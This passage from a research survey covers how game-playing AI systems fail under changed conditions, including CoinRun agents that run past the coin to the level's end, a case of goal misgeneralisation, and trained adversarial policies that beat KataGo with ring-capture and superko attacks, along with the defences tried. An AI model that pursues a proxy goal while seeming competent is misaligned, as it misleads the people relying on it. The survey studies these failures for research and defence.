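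The smaller 2024 study found the opposite for a changed Ms. Pac-Man maze, with the average human score rising from 4,592 to 6,149. But it had as few as three players per game, and their scores varied so widely that the rise may be due to chance. A new maze is arguably just a different task, and neither study shows that it is easier.

### Do agents that recognise objects do better?

Object-centric agents have an inductive bias towards representing a game much as people describe it, as objects with positions, such as a ball and two paddles. This bias protected them well against changes of colour. In River Raid, a game about flying a jet along a river, a new colour scheme cut pixel-based PPO's score from 16,186 to 368, below that of random play. The score of an agent that received object masks, which remove the background and mark where the objects are, fell only from 7,948 to 7,638.

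When the gameplay changed, however, every object-centric agent scored 0 on Kangaroo without its dangers, and three of the six scored 0 on Freeway with stopped cars. The most robust agents chose their actions with a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests on the objects' properties and relations. Their performance fell by less than 30 per cent on 9 of the 15 games.

Giving an agent a list of objects makes colour easy to ignore, but the list still includes every object whose behaviour happened to be predictive in training. The concept-bottleneck agent that revealed the Pong shortcut had such a list and still learned the shortcut. Deleting the opponent from the list fixed this, but somebody first had to know that the opponent was the problem.

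HackAtari covers only Atari games, and because their graphics are stylised, results on them may not show how agents handle more realistic settings. It also has no common scale of difficulty. Moving some shields by three pixels counts as one variation, and so does removing every enemy from the submarine game Seaquest. The average loss across a set of variations therefore depends heavily on which ones the researchers include. Blüml and colleagues also warn that developers may start to tune agents to these particular changes, and a good score would then be weaker evidence of how an agent will handle a new change.

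### Games that always unfold the same way

Atari games are deterministic unless randomness is added, so the same inputs from the same starting point always produce the same game. An agent could in principle do well by memorising a sequence of button presses, without reacting to the screen. *JAXtari* (2026), which introduces an editable suite of Atari-style games, credits Machado and colleagues (2018) with a standard remedy called sticky actions. At each step, the game has a fixed chance of repeating the previous action and ignoring the new one.

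The game is usually given a 25 per cent chance of repeating the agent's previous input instead of taking the new one. If an agent had memorised 20 inputs, each different from the one before, the probability that all of them would take effect on time is 0.75^20, or about 0.3 per cent. Any delay shifts the rest of the game, so the agent has to watch what happens. Evaluators often also add a random wait at the start so that games don't all begin in the same state.

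Blüml and colleagues report that they trained all their agents with sticky actions at this setting, yet these agents still failed on the easier games. Randomness in training only removes assumptions about what it randomises. Sticky actions disrupt a memorised sequence, but the link between the ball and the opponent's paddle is just as close when the agent's own move comes late.

### A coin that never moves

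*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test whether agents could play levels they had not seen in training. A program generates as many levels as the researchers want, with different obstacles in each. But the character always starts at the far left, and the coin is always at the far right. The agent earns a reward only for collecting the coin.

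In levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs to the end behave alike and receive the same rewards, so training doesn't favour the first over the second, however many levels there are. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished the two by moving the coin to a random reachable place in the test levels. Agents often ran past it to the end of the level. Likewise, agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.

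The paper's term for this is goal misgeneralisation, which means that the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but pursues the wrong goal. A CoinRun agent still jumps over obstacles and avoids monsters on its way past the coin, so it would appear to an onlooker to be working well. A Pong agent that faces a lazy opponent, by contrast, can no longer play properly.

A raw success rate can hide goal misgeneralisation. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, trained an agent on 100,000 levels and found that it still collected the relocated coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. But a crude program that only cycled through three ways of moving right collected it in 55.50 per cent, by bumping into it. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from its skill at staying alive rather than from pursuing the coin.

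Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. The more of these levels there were, the less often the agents ignored the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin only in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level, but anywhere within that area, learned to find it throughout the level. Even when the coin's position varies modestly, running to the end sometimes misses it, so training favours the intended goal.

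The remedy seems easy only to someone who already suspects that the coin's position is a problem. The designers of CoinRun varied the obstacles because they wanted to test whether agents could handle new levels, and they left the coin alone because its position did not seem important. The 2023 paper describes an agent meant to work without such foresight, which kept learning in the test levels without rewards. It reports that this agent learned to go for the coin.

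### Rewards that lead away from the goal

Even a system that was never trained can have hidden assumptions. Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *Deceptive Games*, tested 36 planning programs from a competition in general video-game playing. These programs had complete information about the rules and the current state, and could accurately simulate the consequences of any action. With unlimited time, an exhaustive search would always find the best line of play. Real planners have to cut the search short, and each way of doing so assumes something about where good outcomes lie.

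Anderson and colleagues designed games to violate these assumptions. Each planner played each of the 11 levels 10 times, for a total of 360 runs per level. The researchers defined in advance what counted as finding the best route.

Many planners look only a short way ahead, so they rely on immediate rewards leading to larger ones. This assumption fails in the game SisterSaviour, which contains what the paper calls a greed trap. The player can kill a hostage for 2 points or rescue one for 1 point. Rescuing all three gives the player the power to defeat the enemies, who are worth 14 points each, while a player who kills the hostages later loses. Only 14 of the 360 runs reached the required score.

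Other planners save time by searching mainly near moves that already look promising. This assumes that good plans resemble other good plans. In DeceptiZelda, a short, safe path leads to a low-scoring exit, and a corridor full of enemies leads to one worth 10 points. Most plans that enter the corridor end in death, so a planner that samples a few of them is likely to skip the rest. Only 4 runs succeeded on the first level and 13 on the second.

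Planners that generalise from experience do badly in the game WaferThinMints. Each piece of food earns a point until the tenth, which kills the player. Most planners managed this, with 235 successful runs, probably because tree search works out each situation afresh. Three planners that did reasonably well in other games almost always failed in this one, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that these planners had formed a general rule about food. Adding an exit that immediately wins the game cut the number of successful runs to 48.

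Whether the exit result shows that the planners were deceived depends on what one thinks they were supposed to do. A planner that leaves early still wins the game, though with fewer points, so calling it deceived assumes that points matter more than winning. The same objection applies to the safe exit in DeceptiZelda, but not to SisterSaviour, where the tempting choice loses.

No planner found the best route on every level. The top-ranked one, IceLab, found it at least once on 8 of the 11 levels, but succeeded in only 2 of 10 runs on a game called Butterflies. A simple greedy search, ranked 33rd overall, succeeded in 9 of 10 runs on that game. Anderson and colleagues argue from results like these that more sophisticated planners are more vulnerable to certain traps because they rely on more assumptions about typical games. The rankings only partly support this. Several planners that regularly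 lead the competition ranked lower here, and IceLab had never placed above tenth in it. But two of the usual leaders still finished in the top four, and the most basic search methods came last.

### Do newer agents do better?

The evidence from 2026 does not yet answer this question for changed games. *JAXtari* still describes generalisation as a central problem for reinforcement learning and cites the failures on easier Atari games as current. It provides a faster way to run such tests, using games that researchers can edit directly and run on graphics processors.

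Vision-language models take in pictures and text and answer in text, and most have never trained on a particular game the way a PPO agent has. *AtariBench* (2026) tested them on Atari games in fixed 30-second windows. According to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), PPO agents ranked first on 14 of the 16 games where a comparison was possible. But the games were the same ones the PPO agents had trained on, unchanged, so their lead could disappear if the opponent stopped moving or the ball changed colour.

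The survey also describes an experiment that changed only the timing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played 100 generated minigames at their highest difficulty. It passed 75.0 per cent when the game paused while the model computed each move, but only 9.0 per cent when the same games ran in real time.

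## What happens when a board game's size, layout or starting position changes?

Go has the same rules on a 13 × 13 board as on the standard 19 × 19 one, and people move between the two without relearning the game. AlphaGo Zero could not play on the smaller board, because one layer of its network works only with 19 × 19 boards. Later programs accept boards of any size, so researchers can test how much of their skill carries over when the board changes.

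### How the size of the board gets built in

AlphaGo Zero's network outputs one number for each possible move. A 19 × 19 board has 361 points, and passing is also a move, so there are 362 numbers. Near the end of the network, convolutional layers summarise the position in two 19 × 19 grids of numbers. A fully connected layer then combines these 2 × 361 = 722 numbers, with a separate weight for each pair of input and move.

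On a 13 × 13 board, the convolutional layers still run, because a local detector can slide over a grid of any size. But they supply only 2 × 169 = 338 numbers to a layer with weights for 722, so the program stops with an error. Fujita (2024) points out in *AlphaViT* that AlphaZero's design fails after even a small change in board size. The error at least makes the failure obvious. Placing the small board in the corner of an empty large one would remove the error but make matters worse, because the network would treat the missing points as empty and keep producing moves and forecasts.

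A fully convolutional network has no layer of fixed size. Its move output is a grid with the same height and width as the board, and the same detector computes the number for every point. Predicting the result is harder because the output must be a single number whatever the size of the board. The usual solution is global pooling, which condenses a whole grid into one or a few numbers. *Polygames* (Cazenave, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a framework for AlphaZero-style training whose networks keep the maximum and average of each grid.

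Adding up the values in the grid would also give one number for any board, but the total depends on the number of points. If the values are similar throughout, the total for a 19 × 19 board is about 4.5 times (361/81) the total for a 9 × 9 board. Suppose the network turns this total into a forecast with the function tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). On the small board, a slight advantage with a total of 0.2 gives a forecast of 0.20. The same average advantage per point on the large board gives a total of 0.89, which raises the forecast to 0.71 simply because the board is bigger.

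Averaging avoids this problem but introduces another assumption. If a single point decides the game, it contributes 1/81 of the average on the small board and only 1/361 on the large one. The maximum keeps that point's full value, but it can be the same for one threat as for ten.

A network can also have too few layers for a larger board. Each layer of 3 × 3 detectors passes information one point further, so information about a stone needs 8 layers to cross a 9 × 9 board and 18 to cross a 19 × 19 board. A network with ten such layers would run on both boards, but on the larger one its output for a point at one edge could not depend on a stone at the opposite edge.

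### Moving a trained network to another size

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells. One tries to connect the top of the board to the bottom, and the other tries to connect the left side to the right. Cazenave and colleagues trained a network on a 13 × 13 board and found it "immediately strong" on a 19 × 19 board, though it needed some further training before it beat a top-ranked human player. They give no figure for its strength before that training.

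Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, measured this kind of transfer systematically. They used Ludii, a software library of more than 500 board games, and trained a separate network for 20 hours on each version of nine games. Each network then played 300 games on every other version, against the network that had trained on that version. These are the percentages of games that the transferred network won in Hex:

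| Trained on | Played on 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 | 11 × 11 | 13 × 13 | 19 × 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | – | 38 | 15 | 77 | 92 |
| 9 × 9 | 22 | – | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| 11 × 11 | 20 | 30 | – | 100 | 100 |
| 13 × 13 | 5 | 1 | 0 | – | 100 |
| 19 × 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Differences in learning may explain why skill appears to transfer to larger boards but not to smaller ones. Every network trained for 20 hours, which allows much less learning on a large board because each game lasts longer and each move takes more computing. The 19 × 19 network lost on every board, including its own, so it was probably just weak. A 100 per cent score against it is poor evidence that the small-board networks played well on 19 × 19.

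The results in some other games were less lopsided. In Gomoku, where players try to make a line of five stones, transferred networks won between 19 and 66 per cent of their games, perhaps because a line of five looks the same on any board. In Yavalath, another line-making game, the network trained on the smallest board won 11 per cent of its games on the next size up and 0.3 per cent on the largest. It had trained for at least as many rounds as its opponents, so it evidently had not learned enough on a small board to play well on a large one.

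Fujita trained every network for 1,000 rounds regardless of board size, which makes the two directions easier to compare. AlphaViT keeps AlphaZero's search and self-play but replaces the convolutional network with a vision transformer. It divides the board into overlapping patches and attaches a learned position code to each, stretching or shrinking the set of codes to fit the board.

The table gives AlphaViT's Elo ratings. A player rated d points below its opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), which is about 9 per cent when d is 400. Each board had its own tournament, so ratings are comparable only within a row. Plain tree search uses no network and evaluates positions by playing random moves to the end of the game, 400 times per move.

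| Game and board | AlphaViT trained on this size | AlphaViT trained on the other size | Plain tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect 4, 7 × 6 | 1846 | 1202 | 1516 |
| Connect 4, 5 × 4 | 1751 | 1517 | 1563 |
| Gomoku, 9 × 9 | 1966 | 1553 | 1161 |
| Gomoku, 6 × 6 | 1764 | 1645 | 1680 |
| Othello, 8 × 8 | 2017 | 1482 | 1373 |
| Othello, 6 × 6 | 1963 | 1819 | 1579 |

Here the networks lost more when transferred to a larger board (413 to 644 points) than to a smaller one (119 to 234 points). The small-board Connect 4 network did worst. AlphaZero reached 2114 on the full board, while the transferred network had an expected score of only about 14 per cent against plain tree search. The transferred network still returned a forecast and a full set of move probabilities for every position, so only its results would have revealed the problem.

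Stretching the position codes may be part of the reason. The edges of the board keep the same codes, but a given distance between codes covers a different number of squares. Four discs in a row span three-quarters of the width of a five-column board and half the width of a seven-column one, although a win takes four in a row on both.

Fujita also trained one AlphaViT network on all three games at their larger sizes. On the 8 × 8 Othello board, it was rated 1910, within 90 points of AlphaZero. On the 6 × 6 board, its rating fell to 1090, a much larger drop than that of the network trained only on Othello. This was well below the 1363 of a simple minimax program. Each game had appeared in only one size during training, so board size identified the game as reliably as the label supplied with the input. A network that relied on size would have trouble with a 6 × 6 Othello board, but this is only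 one possible explanation.

### When earlier training helps and when it hurts

A network can play badly right after the change and still have learned something useful. In Breakthrough, where players race to get a piece across the board, Soemers and colleagues found that a network trained on a 6 × 6 board won none of its games on an 8 × 8 board. After another 20 hours of training on the larger board, it won 87 per cent. By then it had trained for 40 hours in total and its opponent for 20, so the result shows that the earlier training was worth keeping, but not that it was the best use of the time.

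Sometimes the earlier training still hurt performance after those extra hours, which is known as negative transfer. It was most severe for several networks that first learned Diagonal Hex, in which only diagonal connections count, and then trained on ordinary Hex. Many of them won far fewer than half their games against networks trained only on Hex. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the connection rules may differ too much, and that the forecasts may not carry over because ties are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex but impossible in Hex. Resetting the last layers before the extra training generally made little difference across the games.

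Another test in the same study used Misère Hex, in which completing a connection loses the game. Without further training, networks trained on ordinary Hex won no games of Misère Hex, and networks trained on Misère Hex won no games of ordinary Hex. This is pure concept shift, because the board looks the same but the rule for winning has changed. The input includes the positions of the stones but not that rule, so nothing in it indicates that good positions are now bad.

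In *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation*, Rigaux and Kashima (2024) represent the chess board as a graph rather than a grid, with squares as nodes and possible moves as edges between them. Their network computes one number for each edge, so the number of outputs depends on the board, with 455 for 5 × 5 chess and 1,858 for the standard board. They trained it on 5 × 5 chess and report that it then adapted quickly to 8 × 8, though they trained each version of the network only once.

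A graph could also represent the new knight move, which AlphaZero's fixed list of 4,672 moves cannot, because a programmer could add edges for it. However, each edge carries 15 numbers that describe the move, such as how far it goes and whether a knight could make it, and the new edges would combine these numbers in ways that never occurred in the network's training. Similarly, the small game has no castling, so the network had to learn about it entirely on the larger board. Rigaux and Kashima kept the unused castling inputs in the small game only so that both versions would have inputs of the same length.

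### Scrambling the squares

Convolution assumes that neighbouring squares are related. Researchers can test how much a program gains from this assumption by shuffling the squares into a fixed random order before giving them to the network. The game and the information in the input stay the same, but a 3 × 3 detector now covers nine unrelated squares.

Maras, Kępa and colleagues (2024), in *Fast and Knowledge-Free Deep Learning for General Game Playing (Student Abstract)*, used this permuted-board test to compare convolution with attention, the mechanism at the heart of transformers. In an attention layer, every square can draw on every other square, and the network learns which ones matter. They paired each network with a tree search and recorded how often it beat plain tree search over 400 games:

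| Game | Attention: ordered → scrambled | Convolution: ordered → scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Gomoku, 15 × 15 | 88% → 74% | 44% → 10% |
| Hex, 7 × 7 | 76% → 57% | 44% → 19% |
| Breakthrough, 10 × 10 | 51% → 17% | 47% → 4% |
| Connect Four, 7 × 6 | 72% → 44% | 58% → 49% |
| Hex, 5 × 5 | 83% → 79% | 85% → 86% |
| Breakthrough, 6 × 6 | 99% → 99% | 99% → 97% |

Convolutional networks lost most of their strength in Gomoku when the squares were scrambled. On the smallest boards scrambling hardly mattered, probably because a few layers are enough to connect every square with every other. Across all 13 boards, convolutional networks fell by an average of 13 percentage points and attention networks by 11. In Connect Four, attention networks lost three times as much as convolutional ones. One reason may be that some position codes for attention networks are based on the order of the squares, which would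 bring back a weaker form of convolution's assumption about the board's layout.

A network trained with the squares in order would fail if they were scrambled afterwards, so the test makes sense only if training uses the scrambled order too. The test therefore measures how much a built-in assumption helps a network learn, not how well a finished program handles an unexpected change. The networks learned from at most two hours of generated games. Maras and colleagues caution that longer training could change the results, and more data might well let convolution make up some of the loss.

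### Legal moves and good moves in unfamiliar chess positions

A system can know the rules of a game but play it badly when the position is unfamiliar. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on about 525 million positions from online games, each labelled with the move chosen by the chess engine Stockfish. The network reads the position as a line of text and chooses one of 1,968 possible moves. It does no search, and nothing prevents it from choosing an illegal move.

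Before training, the researchers removed about 2.5 million positions in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of the game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on such positions and on others even further from ordinary chess. The tests included the 959 unfamiliar starting positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank, and artificial boards on which White has a king, two to four rooks and 3 to 15 knights, while Black has only a king.

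| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with unusual pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Rooks and many knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

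The network still followed the rules almost every time. It made four illegal moves on the puzzles with unusual pieces, all involving a pinned piece, which cannot move without exposing its own king to check. There were 342 puzzles with a pin, so this mistake was rare.

The figures for agreement with Stockfish are harder to interpret, because many positions have several good moves. Stockfish's labels in the ordinary test set matched the choices of a newer, deeper-searching Stockfish in only 63 of 100 positions. The network's 56.3 per cent is therefore close to what a perfect imitator of the labels would score. Puzzles are a better test because they have only one good move at each step, and the network did almost as well on them with unusual pieces as without.

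A Chess960 game starts with at most 20 legal moves, many of them reasonable, so matching Stockfish's exact choice is a strict test. A player choosing at random would match it about 5 per cent of the time, so 22.7 per cent is well above chance. The top-ten test is lenient, because ten moves are at least half of those available. On the boards full of knights, a position with nine knights and three rooks has perhaps 65 legal moves, so a random choice would be in the top ten about 15 per cent of the time. The network did no better than that, although many different moves should win with so many extra pieces.

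The network seems to have carried over an opening habit from ordinary chess that depends on where the pieces normally stand. In 695 of the 959 Chess960 positions, it advanced the d-pawn or the c-pawn two squares, both standard first moves in ordinary chess. Stockfish did so in 267 and spread its choices much more widely.

Complete games avoid the problem of judging single moves. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in standard chess, scoring 61 per cent, but fifth in Chess960, scoring 36 per cent. Full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, so the network's difficulty went beyond the opening.

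On the website Lichess, by contrast, the network's rating was about the same in both forms, 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that human opponents also play worse when their memorised openings are useless, whereas Stockfish searches the same way wherever the pieces start. But the opponents were not comparable, since people made up 14 per cent of them in standard chess and 57 per cent in Chess960, and the average opponent was rated 1572 in standard chess and 2041 in Chess960.

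### A game without a white king

In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king. White still wins by checkmate, but Black wins by capturing every white piece. Standard Stockfish cannot play this game because it is designed to win by checkmate, and Black has no king to mate. Its developers made that goal explicit, so anyone who knows the rules of Horde can predict the problem. Mészáros and colleagues therefore used Fairy-Stockfish, a version for chess variants, as the opponent.

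The transformer has no explicit goal, so it could play on the kingless board, and it made legal moves 96 per cent of the time. It came last in the tournament with a score of 15 per cent. The results table lists 31 wins in 250 games as White and 45 in 250 as Black. The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but that is the total for both colours. The transformer probably did better as Black because capturing pieces, which is usually good in ordinary chess, happens to be Black's whole aim in Horde.

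### A grid of squares or a list of objects

One possible remedy for a network that depends too much on particular squares is to describe the board differently. Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, tried two descriptions of the same game. Nine objects of various shapes and colours lie on a 6 × 6 board with a bucket at each corner. The agent has to put every object in a bucket allowed by a hidden rule, which might assign red objects to one bucket and blue ones to another. Its only feedback is whether the game accepts or rejects each move.

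The grid encoding has eight inputs per square, one for each of four shapes and four colours, for a total of 288. The object encoding has a list of 20 numbers for each object, giving its colour, shape, row and column. Both feed the same kind of transformer.

Mathew and colleagues trained the grid-based agents with objects only on the white squares of a checkerboard pattern, then tested them with objects on the other squares too. Error rates rose from 25–35 per cent to 55–75 per cent for most rules, and above 80 per cent for several rules about position. The encoding explains the increase. Half of the 288 inputs were zero throughout training, so training gave no signal for adjusting the weights attached to them. The network therefore did not apply what it had learned about a red square in one place to a red square in another.

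The object encoding has six inputs for rows and six for columns, but none for a particular square, and the white squares include every row and column. It should therefore handle new positions better than the grid encoding, but Mathew and colleagues did not test this. Instead, they tested it on boards with 16 objects, after training that always used nine. Errors rose for most rules, modestly when the rule only matched a colour or shape to a bucket and often much more when it required taking objects in a certain order. Because the grid encoding was tested on new squares and the object encoding on more objects, the results do not show which is more robust.

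The object encoding did make it easier to reuse earlier learning. One rule required agents to take the objects in reading order and put each in the nearest bucket. After practising these two parts separately, agents with the object encoding learned the combined rule in about a fifth of the usual number of moves, while grid-based agents gained little. But practice on some unrelated rules hindered the object-based agents more than the grid-based ones.

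Both kinds of agent also depended on being given their most recent successful moves, which the original software supplied along with the current position. When Mathew and colleagues rewrote the software to supply only the current position, as most modern training tools do, they could not reproduce the earlier learning, and they went back to the old version for all their experiments.

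## How can a superhuman player fail when the rules have not changed?

A game-playing program can meet unfamiliar situations even when the board, the rules and the starting position stay the same, because its opponent chooses half the moves. Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, and a program that learns from self-play trains only on positions from games against copies of itself. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a trained opponent that beat KataGo in 973 of 1,000 games. The opponent made only legal moves and was generally weak enough for amateurs to beat.

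### A few rules of Go

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of the grid or passing. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When a player fills the last liberty of an enemy group, the whole group comes off the board. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever holds more of the board wins.

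Two opposing groups without eyes often end up in a race, and whichever runs out of liberties first loses. The race matters more when the groups are larger, because losing a big group usually loses the game.

### How the attacker trained

KataGo uses the same combination of self-play and tree search as AlphaZero. Researchers measure its search effort in visits, roughly the number of continuations it simulates before each move. In the 1,000-game test KataGo used 4,096 visits, and Wang and colleagues estimate that it is already much stronger than the best human players at that setting.

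The attacker was trained by a method called victim-play. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim, and trained only on its own moves so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used its own network for its own moves and KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This requires the ability to run KataGo's network on any position, but not access to its weights.

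The attacker started from random weights and would have lost almost every game against KataGo at full strength. It therefore trained first against an early version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. Once it could beat the latest network, the researchers gradually increased how much search KataGo used.

The first attacker trained this way exploited the scoring. It secured one corner and left scattered stones in the area KataGo controlled. People would normally agree that those stones were dead, but under the computer rules KataGo had trained with, empty points that border both colours count for neither side. KataGo's network, playing without search, passed too early. The attacker passed in reply and won 99.9 per cent of its games. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while further moves could change the result, and the attacker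 lost all 1,000 games against this version.

### Capturing a ring

The researchers trained another attacker against the version of KataGo that could no longer pass early, and this attacker found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring, fills its liberties and captures it. KataGo typically forecasts a win with more than 99 per cent confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The failure is silent because the forecast changes only when KataGo can no longer save the group.

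More search helps KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence. The attacker's win rate fell from 97.3 per cent at 4,096 visits to 82 per cent at one million and 72 per cent at ten million. At ten million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at each of the two higher settings, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 72 per cent figure runs from about 58 to 84 per cent.

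Humans can exploit the weakness too, and other Go programs share it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically unbeatable. Other people have since used the method against four more strong programs. The attacker itself, with no retraining, won 6.1 per cent of its games against one of them, Leela Zero, and 3.5 per cent against another, ELF OpenGo.

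People also have little trouble defending against the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the defense is easy to explain to a novice.

### Why self-play might miss the weakness

Self-play can fail to remove such weaknesses, even though the opponent improves along with the program and benefits from exploiting its mistakes. Idealised versions of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real self-play can keep cycling through the same strategies in games like rock-paper-scissors, where each choice beats one and loses to another. Some researchers had argued that this matters less among highly skilled players of games like Go. But KataGo, which beats strong humans, loses to an attacker that amateurs can beat.

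AlphaZero-style programs learn to forecast results by training on the outcomes of their own games, which suggests how an error could survive. If both sides wrongly treat a ring as safe, the opponent won't try to capture it, and the side that owns it will usually win. The result then confirms the wrong forecast. This explanation fits the evidence, but neither study tested it directly.

### Three attempts to fix it

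In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training it on the attack by starting 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. That share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent as players found more examples. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further against a KataGo network from May 2023, and it then won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

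Tseng and colleagues took up the problem from there. They tested KataGo's later networks and two further defences, and trained new attackers against each:

| Defence | Attacker | Victim's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | "Gift" attacker | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024) | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
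| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The ring attacker's score against the December 2023 network was down to 27 per cent at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the study. KataGo's developer then added positions from that attack and the gift attack to its training data. A new attacker that built a larger, oblong ring still won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 network, also at 65,536 visits.

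The gift attack relies on superko rather than a ring. This rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two of its stones, and then needs to capture one stone in return. Superko prohibits that recapture, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life.

KataGo had trained with superko, and its input marks the moves that superko forbids. Plausibly, the rule affects the best move so rarely that training did little to teach the network to use this information. More search weakens the gift attack much faster than the ring attacks, probably because the mistake becomes apparent within a few moves.

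In each of the defence's nine rounds, the victim played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved victim. By the end, the victim lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had trained against, but it still lost to the fresh attacker, which had used less than 5 per cent as much computing power as the victim.

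Whether the nine rounds failed depends on how much search the victim uses. The fresh attacker's success rate fell from 81 per cent at 512 visits to 4 per cent at 4,096, and further training did not improve it. But the ninth-round attacker, which had trained for longer, still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

All nine attackers used rings, which varied in size, location and the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues say these differences are subtle to people and hardly change how difficult the attack is to stop. However, the victim had to learn to resist each variant more or less separately. Tseng and colleagues still think training on a large enough collection of attacks might work, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

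### Is convolution to blame?

All the programs known to be vulnerable probably used convolutional networks. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local procedure for deciding whether a group is alive, which fails on larger groups. For example, a network could count liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. In a chain with two ends, the count for each liberty would reach a given stone by only one route, but in a ring it could arrive from both sides and be added twice, making the group seem safer than it is. Nobody has shown that KataGo's network does this.

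To test whether convolution was the cause, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, whose attention layers span the whole board. They trained the transformer from scratch on games against itself. It beat professionals in two of three games, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it as "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits.

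The transformer lost 78 per cent of its games to a retrained ring attacker, even with twice that amount of search. The original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, also beat the transformer in 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. It was too weak to have won even these few games by ordinary play. The transformer even misjudged rings on 11 × 11 boards. The weakness therefore doesn't require convolution, although a deeper transformer or some other architecture might still avoid it.

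Tseng and colleagues call self-play "a likely remaining candidate". They suggest that playing only an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way may discourage exploration. Their experiment changed the architecture but kept self-play, so it could provide evidence against convolution as the cause without establishing that self-play was responsible. They acknowledge that deep learning more generally could also be the cause. A direct test would train similar networks another way, for instance against a varied population of opponents, and then attack those networks just as hard.

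*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) complicates both explanations. It compares a purely convolutional network with one that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games that the ring attacker had played, attacks had a 70.44 per cent probability of success against the convolutional network and 23.91 per cent against the mixed one. Architecture therefore seems to affect how severe the weakness is, even if it isn't the sole cause. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and KataGo's history shows that resisting an old attack is little guarantee of resisting a new one.

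Both networks learned from a million games between strong human players, not from self-play, and the convolutional one was still highly vulnerable. Self-play therefore can't be the only source of the weakness. Rings are probably scarce in human games too, so a shortage of examples could explain the failures under both kinds of training.

Rare patterns also cause trouble for programs that solve life-and-death problems, the Go puzzles about whether a group survives. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined programs that combine a neural network with a search that can prove the answer, and found that the network misjudged some rare patterns. In one corner problem, the network gave a slow move nearly twice the probability of the move that eventually solved the problem, and one version of the search ran about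 300,000 simulations on the slow move. The search still found a proof, which is easier in a small local problem than in a complete game.

KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a 2026 notice from a company that offers Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. That is encouraging, but earlier versions were vulnerable to attack despite their strength in ordinary play. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with KataGo's developer, still lists circular groups among the problems for Go programs. It is not yet known whether a newly trained attacker could beat the new networks.

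### Nim, where most of the board tells you nothing

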